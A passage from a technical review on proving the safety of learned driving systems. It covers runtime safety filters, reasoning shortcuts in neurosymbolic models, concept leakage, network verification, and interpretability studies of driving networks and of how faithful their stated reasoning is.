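In the team's simulation, a was 7.5 metres per second squared, L was 0.01 seconds and D was about 21 metres for the back of a saloon car, which gives a speed limit of 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. The researchers ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, and in some they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list. Below that limit, the outcomes of these runs matched those of a car that had braked from the start.

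The guarantee is easy to recalculate when a premise changes. The longest delay that Bansal and colleagues measured in the safety layer's software was nearly 0.05 seconds, which would lower the speed limit to 17.4 metres per second. By their rule of thumb, the lidar's range falls to a tenth in haze, where the speed limit would be about 12 metres per second, and to a hundredth in dense fog, where it would be less than 4. No comparable calculation exists for a neural detector, because nobody can derive its range from its design.

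### What an end-to-end system can borrow

A network that maps pixels directly to steering and braking reports no gap or speed, so engineers could write its contract about actions instead. The contract would require the network, in each true state, to output an action that keeps the car safe. Testers could check this in a simulator, where they know the true state. But conformance would then mean that every action is safe, so the correctness proof would add nothing. All the evidence for safety would come from testing, as it does without a contract.

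A runtime validation layer with its own perception is more useful. Such layers, which control engineers also call safety filters, rely on a control invariant set, which is a set R of safe states where every state has at least one action that leads to a state in R. Before each action, the filter calculates the next state. If that state is in R, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that stays in R. A car that starts in R therefore never leaves it.

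A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. R therefore contains the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The filter checks ten times a second. If the gap is 12 metres and the network proposes to keep the same speed, the gap will be 11 metres at the next check, so the filter allows it. If the gap is 10.5 metres, the same proposal would reduce it to 9.5, so the filter brakes. If the measured gap can be wrong by up to 1 metre, the filter has to subtract 1 metre from each measurement, so it brakes earlier.

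This argument doesn't depend on the network that proposed the action, so it applies equally to PilotNet and to a model with 34 billion parameters. The assumed limit on perception error now applies to the filter's perception, which needs its own contract or derived limit. The filter also needs different sensors from the network's, as far as possible, to reduce the risk of a common-cause failure.

*Perception Simplex* can't be attached to an end-to-end network without changes, however, because its safety layer compares two lists of objects. Bansal and colleagues explain the purpose of the comparison with the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes if Apollo has missed the deer. If Apollo has detected it, the layer doesn't intervene, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or braking hard might cause a worse collision with other traffic and the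 layer can't determine which option is best. When an end-to-end network provides no list, the layer can't tell whether the network missed the deer or decided not to avoid it. A system like UniAD does provide a list, but an object on it might have no effect on the driving.

The filter must therefore check the proposed path itself, which makes it intervene much more often around moving objects. *Perception Simplex* treats an obstacle as a collision risk if it could reach the car's path before the car can stop. A car at 10 metres per second takes 2 seconds to stop under the braking assumed above. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so almost anyone near the kerb counts as a risk. This causes little trouble when the layer brakes only for people the driving software missed. Without a list to compare, the same rule would make the car brake for nearly every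 pedestrian on a narrow pavement. To avoid this, engineers would have to assume that most people on the pavement stay there, and the proof would no longer cover a person who steps off the kerb.

The filter also enforces only rules about things its perception can detect. Depth Clustering finds solid objects above the road, so a filter that uses it can't stop a network from running a red light or driving on the wrong side of an empty road.

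### When stopping is unsafe

The proof for a safety filter requires a fallback action that is always safe. For cars this is usually braking, which is the only response in *Perception Simplex*. But braking does not always meet this requirement, because something can still run into the stopped car.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 53 metres to stop but has only 45, and hits the stationary car at 10 metres per second. Under the RSS rules the driver behind was following too closely, but the crash would not have happened without the filter.

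False alarms therefore have to be very rare. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes 36,000 scans an hour, so a false alarm in one scan out of 100,000 would cause an emergency stop about every three hours. Engineers could require an obstacle to appear in three successive scans before the car brakes, but at 20 metres per second the car travels 4 metres while it waits for the second and third scans. The speed limit would have to account for this delay, and noise could also hide a real obstacle in one of the three scans.

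Stopping can be dangerous even when the alarm is genuine, for example on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Pulling over first would often be better, but the filter would need to find a free space and predict the traffic around it. Those tasks require many of the capabilities that Bansal and colleagues removed to make their detector simple enough to analyse.

Other vehicles have different fallbacks. Sun and colleagues' quadcopter can hover and take another measurement with almost no penalty. The aircraft in the landing study can't stop in the air, so it has to climb away and try again. A filter must trigger the climb while the aircraft still has enough height and speed.

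## Experiments on neurosymbolic systems

In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network recognises things like red lights and pedestrians, and rules written by people determine what the system does. It can therefore enforce a rule about red lights, which a lidar checker can't.

The network turns each image into probabilities for a list of named concepts. Suppose it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "red light" 0.2, and the rule is to stop for either. The rule layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that require stopping, which equals 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. During training, developers adjust the network to make the right answer more probable. They usually have no labels for the concepts, because recorded driving shows whether the car stopped, but someone would have to mark every pedestrian and traffic light by hand.

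The rules are easy to verify because they operate on concepts rather than pixels. Even 21 yes-or-no concepts have only about 2.1 million combinations, and a logic solver can cover them all. Engineers can therefore prove that the system always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. This proof guarantees that the system stops for real pedestrians only if the concept is true whenever a pedestrian is there.

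### Right answers from swapped concepts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which that condition fails. A car's network learns from images labelled "stop" or "go" and comes to classify pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops for them, so nothing in training corrects the mistake. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), includes the full swap, in which the network also classifies red lights as pedestrians. Developers then put the same network into an ambulance and add a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

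| What is in the road scene | What the swapped network reports | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, swapped concepts | Ambulance rule, correct concepts | Ambulance rule, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
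| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The two columns for the ordinary rule are identical, so "stop" and "go" labels cannot distinguish the two assignments, however many labels there are. Under the ambulance rule, the assignments differ in two rows, and in one of those rows the ambulance drives at a pedestrian.

The swap is one of many possible shortcuts. Three of the four scenes require stopping, and the network can label each of them with any of the three concept combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 27 assignments that fit the training data perfectly, of which 26 are reasoning shortcuts. According to the overview, shortcuts are possible whenever more than one combination of concepts leads to the same answer. If the system instead had to output twice the first concept plus the second, every combination would give a different number, so no shortcut would be possible.

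*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) identifies symmetries in the rules as the source of some shortcuts. "Pedestrian" and "red light" play the same role in the ordinary rule, so exchanging them leaves the rule unchanged. A network that reports only a red light in all three stopping scenes also fits the data, but no exchange of names produces this shortcut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) shows that symmetries account for all shortcuts only under a special mathematical condition. An engineer who removes the symmetry between two concepts may therefore still have shortcuts left.

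### Task scores beside concept scores

Marconato and colleagues measured how often this happens in practice. One test used pairs of handwritten digit images, labelled only with their sum. Training included 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. A network could then read a 4 and an 8 as a 3 and a 9 and still report 12. The study tested three well-known neurosymbolic designs. DeepProbLog computes the answer from the rules, as in the example above, while Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks penalise the network during training when it breaks them.

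They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 concepts and four actions: go forward, stop, turn left and turn right. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a suite that includes SDD-OIA, a computer-generated version of BDD-OIA in which researchers control what each image contains.

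The scores below are F1 scores, which fall with both missed and false detections and reach 100 when there are none.

| Test | System | Concept labels in training | Task score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | None | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digit sums | Semantic Loss | None | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Digit sums | Logic Tensor Networks | None | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | None | 71.4 | 39.4 |
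| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | Yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | None | 80 | 49 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | None | 82 | 46 |
| SDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | About 700 images | 60 | 61 |

Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits. Scores near zero therefore mean that the networks misread the digits consistently, as expected if they had learned a shortcut.

The driving results are harder to interpret. Adding concept labels on BDD-OIA raised the concept score by 21 points, which roughly measures the damage from shortcuts. But a network that learned the concepts from labels alone also reached only 60.3. Most of the remaining shortfall probably has more ordinary causes, such as small or distant objects and wrong labels. Marconato and colleagues found many images with wrong labels for turning left.

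Bortolotti and colleagues ran the ambulance test on SDD-OIA. With the new rule, DeepProbLog's task score fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 82 to 72. An ordinary network without rules fell from 93 to 47, which is unsurprising, since it has no rule for anyone to edit. A classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also has no rules, yet it fell only from 90 to 81 although its measured concept score was the lowest of all. The drop in task score is therefore a poor measure of concept quality on its own. (The researchers had to extract the concepts of these last two systems from their activations, which adds noise.)

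Developers can sometimes look for shortcuts before training a model. The countrss tool in rsbench translates the problem into a logic formula and counts the formula's solutions. For a rule that is true only when three concepts are all true, it counts 6 shortcuts if the training data contain every combination of the concepts, and 48 or 336 if they contain a single example, depending on that example's answer. The tool works on every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, the only one with real driving images.

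### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to change the architecture. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the sums of all 100 digit pairs, and between 83% and 100% of the accurate networks had learned a shortcut, depending on the design. When the same small network had to read each digit separately, none had. In the driving example, a "pedestrian" output that could depend only on pedestrians would likewise rule out all 26 shortcuts. But the system must find the pedestrian in the street scene before it can process the pedestrian separately. Separate processing also requires complete data. The three digit systems in the table read each digit separately but failed because they had seen only 16 pairs.

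Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a limited set of them alone did little on those 16 pairs. Concept scores stayed near zero for two of the designs and reached 21.5 for Semantic Loss. Marconato and colleagues then added two training penalties that need no labels, one to encourage the network to use all the digits and one to require it to be able to redraw the image. With the labels and both penalties combined, DeepProbLog reached 96.2 and Logic Tensor Networks 98.5. Semantic Loss reached only 47.2, possibly because it has an extra learned layer between concepts and answer. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also find that how developers connect the rules to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts appear.

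Labelling all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA's 16,082 training images takes about 338,000 yes-or-no judgements. Even full labelling guarantees nothing about combinations of concepts that are missing from the images, and 2.1 million combinations are possible. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses only a handful of labelled examples per concept and makes the network compare each new image with them. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster inside the network. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including full labelling and this method, prevented every shortcut.

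A second task can replace concept labels. When the digit networks had to give both the sum and the product of each pair, all three designs scored above 98 on concepts. The ambulance's driving rule could serve as the second task for the car. If training included correct answers under both rules, only 4 of the 27 assignments would remain, and all four report a pedestrian exactly when one is there. The remaining mistakes are about whether the light is also red when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the answer under either rule. This training would require recordings of emergency driving, including scenes where an ambulance stops for someone at a red light.

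Extra rules can also help expose the swap. If the rules state that a light is never red and green at once, a pedestrian crossing against a green light would reveal the error, because the network would report both colours. This works only if such scenes are in the training data. The overview lists no test of rule editing on any of its benchmark tasks.

If shortcuts can't be removed, a system might at least signal which concepts are unreliable. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes a network that gives "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability when the training data can't separate them. An ambulance could then stop whenever the concepts are uncertain. Most neurosymbolic systems cannot express this uncertainty, because they treat concepts as independent given the image (*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, 2025). If each concept independently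 has a probability of 0.5, the ordinary rule gives "go" a 25% probability, the chance that neither is present, even in a scene that always requires stopping. Training penalises that answer and pushes the network back to a confident one, whether or not it is correct.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Vision-language models can avoid the labelling work because they have already learned what "pedestrian" means from captioned images, so the word's meaning no longer depends on which answers happen to fit the rules. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), a vision-language model describes the image and a program does the reasoning, which gave better answers than prompting the model directly. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to write the rules, and a vision model to judge how strongly each concept is present.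 It draws the concepts from training images, because concepts taken only from the names of the answers were weakly connected to anything visible.

However, better answers don't show that the concepts are right. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) replaced human concept labels with labels from vision-language models and scored both the answers and the concepts. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, a system with CLIP labels scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task and 0.31 on concepts. A comparable system with human labels scored 0.99 on both. On bird photographs, a detector called Grounding DINO supplied much better labels, and the concept score reached 0.79, compared with 0.91 for human labels.

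The models in this comparison are old and small, and current ones would probably name coloured shapes far more reliably. But Debole and colleagues' result about measurement doesn't depend on the models' age. A developer who looked only at the task scores would have approved concepts that were mostly wrong, so a driving system with machine-made labels still needs a human-labelled sample to check those labels against.

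### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first and the answer second, but it learns the second step instead of taking it from written rules. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on knee X-rays and bird photographs. It was about as accurate as ordinary networks, and a user could correct a mistaken concept and get a better answer. The approach relies on the image affecting the answer only through the concepts.

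In 2021, Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. reported that concept scores can also carry information about things other than the concept. Because a score is a number such as 0.93 rather than a yes or no, a system can learn to use the decimals to encode anything that helps it answer. Debole et al. illustrate this leakage with a system that guesses whether a celebrity is male. Its score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team in the photograph, which helps the system guess but is unrelated to age.

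Debole and colleagues measured leakage using the concepts that should be least useful for the task. They compared how well a simple classifier could predict the answer from the true values of these concepts and from the model's scores for them. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the celebrity photographs was 0.41 with human labels and up to 0.99 with labels from a vision-language model. On the bird photographs it was at most 0.10. Leakage therefore varies greatly with the task, and human labels don't prevent it.

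A more recent measure, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), uses information theory. *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines it for each concept as

max(0, [I(c, y) − I(c*, y)] / H(y)),

where I(c, y) is the information that the predicted concept carries about the answer, I(c*, y) is the information that the true concept carries, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic one. A third design scored 0.002, which looks excellent, but that model predicts the answer from the image and doesn't use its concepts for it at all. A low leakage score is good news only if the answer really depends on the concepts. The same question arises for UniAD, whose planner draws on image features as well as on the tracks that engineers can read.

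Leakage affects a proof differently depending on which scores the proof covers. Suppose a learned final layer triggers braking when the "pedestrian" score exceeds 0.8. A proof that checks only the values 0 and 1 would show that the car brakes for pedestrians, yet the car would not brake at a score of 0.7, which most people would read as a detection. Engineers can avoid this error by proving the property for every score between 0 and 1. That proof remains valid when the concept leaks, but the score may no longer represent pedestrians. If training has raised the score for roadworks and lowered it for people standing well back from the kerb, the theorem describes how the car responds to a general reason for braking.

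Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 before the final step prevents most leakage, in which scores carry information beyond their stated concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix, and 21 rounded concepts can still encode 2.1 million different messages for a learned layer to use. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the answer, so a model that still predicts it well must be getting the information another way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design trained without human concept labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores. Fixed rules over rounded concepts leave the least room for leakage because they use only the stated concepts, but they remain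 open to reasoning shortcuts.

### Verifying the network and the rules together

A proof about the rules assumes the concepts are correct, so some researchers have tried to verify the whole chain from pixels to decision. Xie and colleagues used a second network to define concepts such as "stop sign" in the specification, and tested this approach on German traffic signs. They shrank each image to 16 × 16 pixels, and the network under test had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. For each of ten kinds of sign, they tried to prove that whenever the second network detects the sign, the network under test classifies it correctly. Their verifier proved this for every network they trained, over all possible images. The same property failed on handwritten digits in every case the verifier could decide.

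Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution made the sign networks easier to prove correct. The proofs don't cover signs that the second network misses.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, worked with real driving images of 240 × 320 pixels in colour, or 230,400 input values. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rule was to brake for either hazard. They converted the rule into additions and multiplications and attached it to the two networks, so that a standard verifier could treat everything as one large network. The output is the probability that the decision obeys the rule:

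P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

A test image passed if this value stayed above 0.5 for every permitted change to the pixels. With changes of up to 0.00001, 96.8% of the images passed. The share fell to 82.6% at 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit camera can record is about 0.004. The largest change tested is about a quarter of that, so each proof covers at most one image that such a camera could produce.

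These figures may understate how robust the networks are, because the verifier passed intervals through the layers. This method takes only a tenth of a second per image but gives loose bounds. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter methods, and training designed for verification, to allow much larger pixel changes. The rules themselves are a minor obstacle. In a test on sums of five digits, calculating the rule part exactly raised the share of verified cases only from 76.7% to 78.3%. But exact calculation becomes impractical as the rules grow, and with larger pixel changes it verified no five-digit sums in 72 hours.

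The property can hold when both networks miss a red light, which is a more serious limit than the size of the changes. Suppose the detector gives a real red light a probability of 0.01 and detects no car, and the second network accelerates with a probability of 0.99. The formula gives 0.99, so the image passes even though the car runs the light. The proof establishes only that the two networks agree with each other under the rule. Both learned from frames of the same 22 videos, so the same unusual traffic light could well mislead both.

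### Machine-readable traffic law

If rules and perception are separate, a government could write the rules once, in a form that software can execute. Every manufacturer would then use the same definition of when to stop, and a regulator could automatically check a car's decisions against it. After a crash, investigators could run the recorded concepts through the published rules. The fault would lie in perception if the concepts were wrong, or in what the car did with the decision if the concepts were correct and the rules gave the right decision for them. Amending the law would require a new rules file instead of new training data.

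Some advocates of this kind of explicit reasoning have a commercial interest in it. In *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge*, an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, Horrocks (2026) names "proving how they think" as the real challenge. Horrocks co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which makes rule-based reasoning software and which Samsung bought in 2024. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence, and there is little so far for traffic law.

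Some rules about what a road scene can contain are easy to write down. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which concerns turning written requirements into logic, includes a list of them. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time, and a pedestrian cannot be indicating left. Traffic law also tells drivers to take reasonable care or to proceed when it is safe, but someone would have to replace such phrases with distances and speeds before software could apply them.

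The main attraction is that the law can be changed without retraining, but this is also the main risk. A shortcut that is harmless under the rules used in training can become dangerous when those rules change, as with the ambulance. A regulator who publishes executable rules would therefore also need to specify what the words in them refer to. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could publish reference networks for concepts like "stop sign". Manufacturers would then share a definition that a verifier can use, but they would also share any mistakes in it.

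## Interpretability experiments on learned representations

In a neurosymbolic system, people choose the concepts first and then train a network to report them. Interpretability researchers start with a trained network, look inside it for quantities that seem to represent a distance or a traffic light, and test what those quantities do. If this worked well enough, engineers could recover from an end-to-end system the kind of number needed for a proof.

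How good a result must be depends on which of three claims the evidence supports. Let x be the camera input, F(x) the network's output, and r(x) a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, that a researcher reads from the activations.

- The information is present: a probe can compute r(x) from the activations.
- The network uses it: changing r inside the network changes the output.
- Nothing else matters: for every x in a stated set, F(x) differs from G(r(x)) by at most δ, where G is a function that engineers can write down.

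Only the third claim supports a proof. Suppose G brakes at 5 metres per second squared whenever r is below 16 metres, and δ is 1. The network then brakes at 4 or more whenever r is below 16, and engineers can redo the stopping calculation with that figure. Without a δ, a different signal could still cancel the braking in some other scene, even after a thousand successful edits to r. Engineers would also need a perception contract for r, since the proof does not establish how close r is to the true distance.

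### A board inside a move predictor

The best-studied example of emergent perception is a network that plays Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. The network never received a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

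To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the team trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network of the same design. This comparison matters because a flexible probe might work out the board from the move list by itself, and its success would then not be evidence that the network tracked the board.

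Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly at first. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so it records a black disc differently on alternate turns. When they trained simple probes on "mine" and "theirs", accuracy rose to about 99%. A probe can therefore miss information that the network holds if the researcher trains it on the wrong labels.

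Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board by adjusting the activations until the probe classified one disc as flipped. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which could otherwise have restored the old board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could hardly have memorised the answers.

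These experiments establish the first two claims about as firmly as anyone has for a trained network, but they don't establish the third. An average of 0.12 errors means that up to one altered board in eight has a mistake, and the tests used only about a thousand boards, while Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions. A 2024 follow-up, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, found that the network seems to update its board with many narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of squares, instead of one general procedure. A proof would have to account for the exceptions to each rule.

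Vafa, Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks that do well in tested cases can fail outside them. They trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan, and the networks chose valid turns nearly every time. But when the researchers forced detours with a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from one network dropped from almost 100% to about two thirds. The street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist.

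### Features in driving networks

Researchers can't write down the full state of a street as they can for an Othello board, so those who study driving networks usually use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find candidate features. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look at the scenes that activate a feature most strongly and infer what it represents.

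*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas et al., 2026) uses an autoencoder to study a planner that relies on one front camera. The planner proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks the one it scores best. Before doing so, it combines the relevant information into a single vector of 384 numbers, which is the autoencoder's input. The features tended to be active together in four groups, and the most active group correctly indicated whether the car's route led left, right or straight on in 98.3% of scenes.

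That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the developers supply the route instruction to that same vector at the start. When the team varied the inputs separately, the instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image accounted for the other 33%, more than half of it in combination with the other two inputs. (These shares depend on which instructions and motions the team chose to compare.)

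A better test of perception used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians to photographs, while all other inputs stayed the same. In one example, a red light changed the chosen path from driving on to stopping, and a handful of features shifted sharply. If those features carry the information that makes the car stop, increasing them directly should produce braking. Gagvani and colleagues tried this with the features that had responded most to each type of edit. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of interventions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so each explains only about 3% of the variation in the other.

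The network clearly reacts to red lights, but the features that respond most visibly account for little of that reaction. The tests were also open-loop, meaning that no car drove the altered paths, so the consequences of driving them were not observed.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, had more success with interventions. They placed an autoencoder inside a planner called GTRS, which gives each path in a fixed list separate ratings for collisions, lane keeping, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. Several features were active when a car was close ahead. These features affected the collision ratings much more strongly for paths that would hit the car, as they should. But one of them also influenced the traffic light rating. Cars ahead often stop at lights, so the correlation holds in the training data, but it doesn't help at a red light with no car ahead, and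 it could mislead the planner behind a driver who runs the light.

When Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features that seemed harmful, the planner's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner left the drivable area less often and chose fewer paths that led to collisions, but it also made less progress along the route.

The unedited scores are more informative about guarantees. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder and 0.496 with it, although the rebuilt activations captured 99.5% of the variance in the originals. A smaller autoencoder captured 98.1% and lowered the score to 0.418, while a larger one captured 99.2% and raised it to 0.552. An explanation can therefore account for nearly all of a network's activity and still omit or add something that strongly affects the driving.

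Experiments on robot arms have produced similar kinds of results. Häon, Stocking and colleagues reported in 2025 that two robot models contain directions in their activations associated with words such as "fast" and "up", and that amplifying these directions changed how the arms moved. According to Gagvani and colleagues, Swann and colleagues steered a robot model with features from sparse autoencoders. All these results support the second claim, some strongly, but none puts a limit on δ.

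### Reasons stated in words

Vision-language-action models such as *Alpamayo-R1* write a reason before they act. If that reason caused the action, the search for features would be unnecessary. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually decides. A model's reasoning can be functional without being faithful. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some architectures the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

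The most direct way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its driving path is to change the reasoning and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a path from the edited text and the same camera images. The edits deleted the text, rewrote the decision (for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or negated it with a fixed template. Since a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras to measure how far the path moved without visual input.

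The first three columns of figures below, calculated from the study's average displacements, give the effect of each edit as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column counts scenes in which the unedited text described an upcoming move to the left or right and the path ended on that side.

| Model and test set | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Path matched stated side |
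|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 1% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 1% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | 4% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 3% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 18% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 fail in opposite ways. AutoVLA's text usually describes its path correctly, but changing the meaning of the text has little effect on the path, so something in the image probably causes both. Deleting the text has a larger effect, perhaps because the model has rarely had to act without it. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to the meaning of its text, but the side named in the text predicts the side it moves to no better than chance.

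That second finding may be partly due to the measurement. Alpamayo's sentences often describe a small nudge within the lane, but Manalu and colleagues judged the direction from where the path ended. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left around a parked lorry can still end up to the right of where it started. Comparing the path with the lane would be fairer. The median endpoints are harder to explain this way. Those for "left" and "right" differed by 0.01 metres in Alpamayo-1.5 and by 7.06 metres in AutoVLA on DriveLM.

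The 19% figure doesn't measure the share of the decision that comes from the text, because blanking every camera is an extreme change. Rewriting the decision text still moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average, which can matter on a narrow street. A weak response to the text can even be desirable, since the car should ignore an inserted "the path is clear" when a pedestrian is in view. But if the car can ignore its stated reasons, investigators can't rely on them to explain why it acted.

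Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the images, such as a lorry that the model had given as the reason for its decision, producing edited scenes for 425 objects across three models. The new text never described the erased object as present, so the stated reasons do depend on the image. However, the new path didn't always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

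Other studies have found broadly similar results. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that in simulated driving on VLADriveBench, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning influences its actions and ORION's doesn't. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. A model's score was unrelated to how well its paths adapted to the same changes.

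*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking whether the model's text and path agree while the car is driving. A check like this can detect when Alpamayo-1.5 describes one manoeuvre and makes another, but not when a model misses a pedestrian in both its text and its path.

### Proofs made shorter by an explanation

A few researchers have tried to establish the third claim and turn it into a theorem. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did so for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each network reads a short list of numbers, typically four from 0 to 63, and must output the largest. It has a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each item gets, and the network is right about 99.9% of the time.

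The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, lists of four numbers and count the mistakes. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. But there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers, so a proof for that length has to cover many lists at once, and an explanation of the mechanism can help us decide how to group them.

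The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The network can therefore err only if smaller numbers attract too much weight or disturb the output after copying. For each combination of largest number, final number (which sets the attention weights) and rival, the proof can fill the rest of the list with the most harmful choice. If the network is still right, it is right for every list with that combination. The proof has to check roughly 64³ combinations, or 262,144, and this number hardly grows as the list gets longer.

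Even shorter proofs replace the network's weight matrices with simple approximations. For example, the attention weights depend mostly on one direction in the activations that represents size. The explanation doesn't cover what the approximation leaves out, so the proof has to assume that this remainder always has the worst possible effect.

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 1 unit over its nearest rival, and the unexplained part consists of 100 terms that each change that lead by at most 0.02 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, the terms typically add up to 0.2 or less, and the network is right. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 2, which is more than the lead. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. It gets worse when several approximated matrices are multiplied together, and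 because of it, their shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy far below the true one. Across 151 trained networks and 102 ways of constructing the proof, the more faithful the explanation was, the tighter the bound on accuracy.

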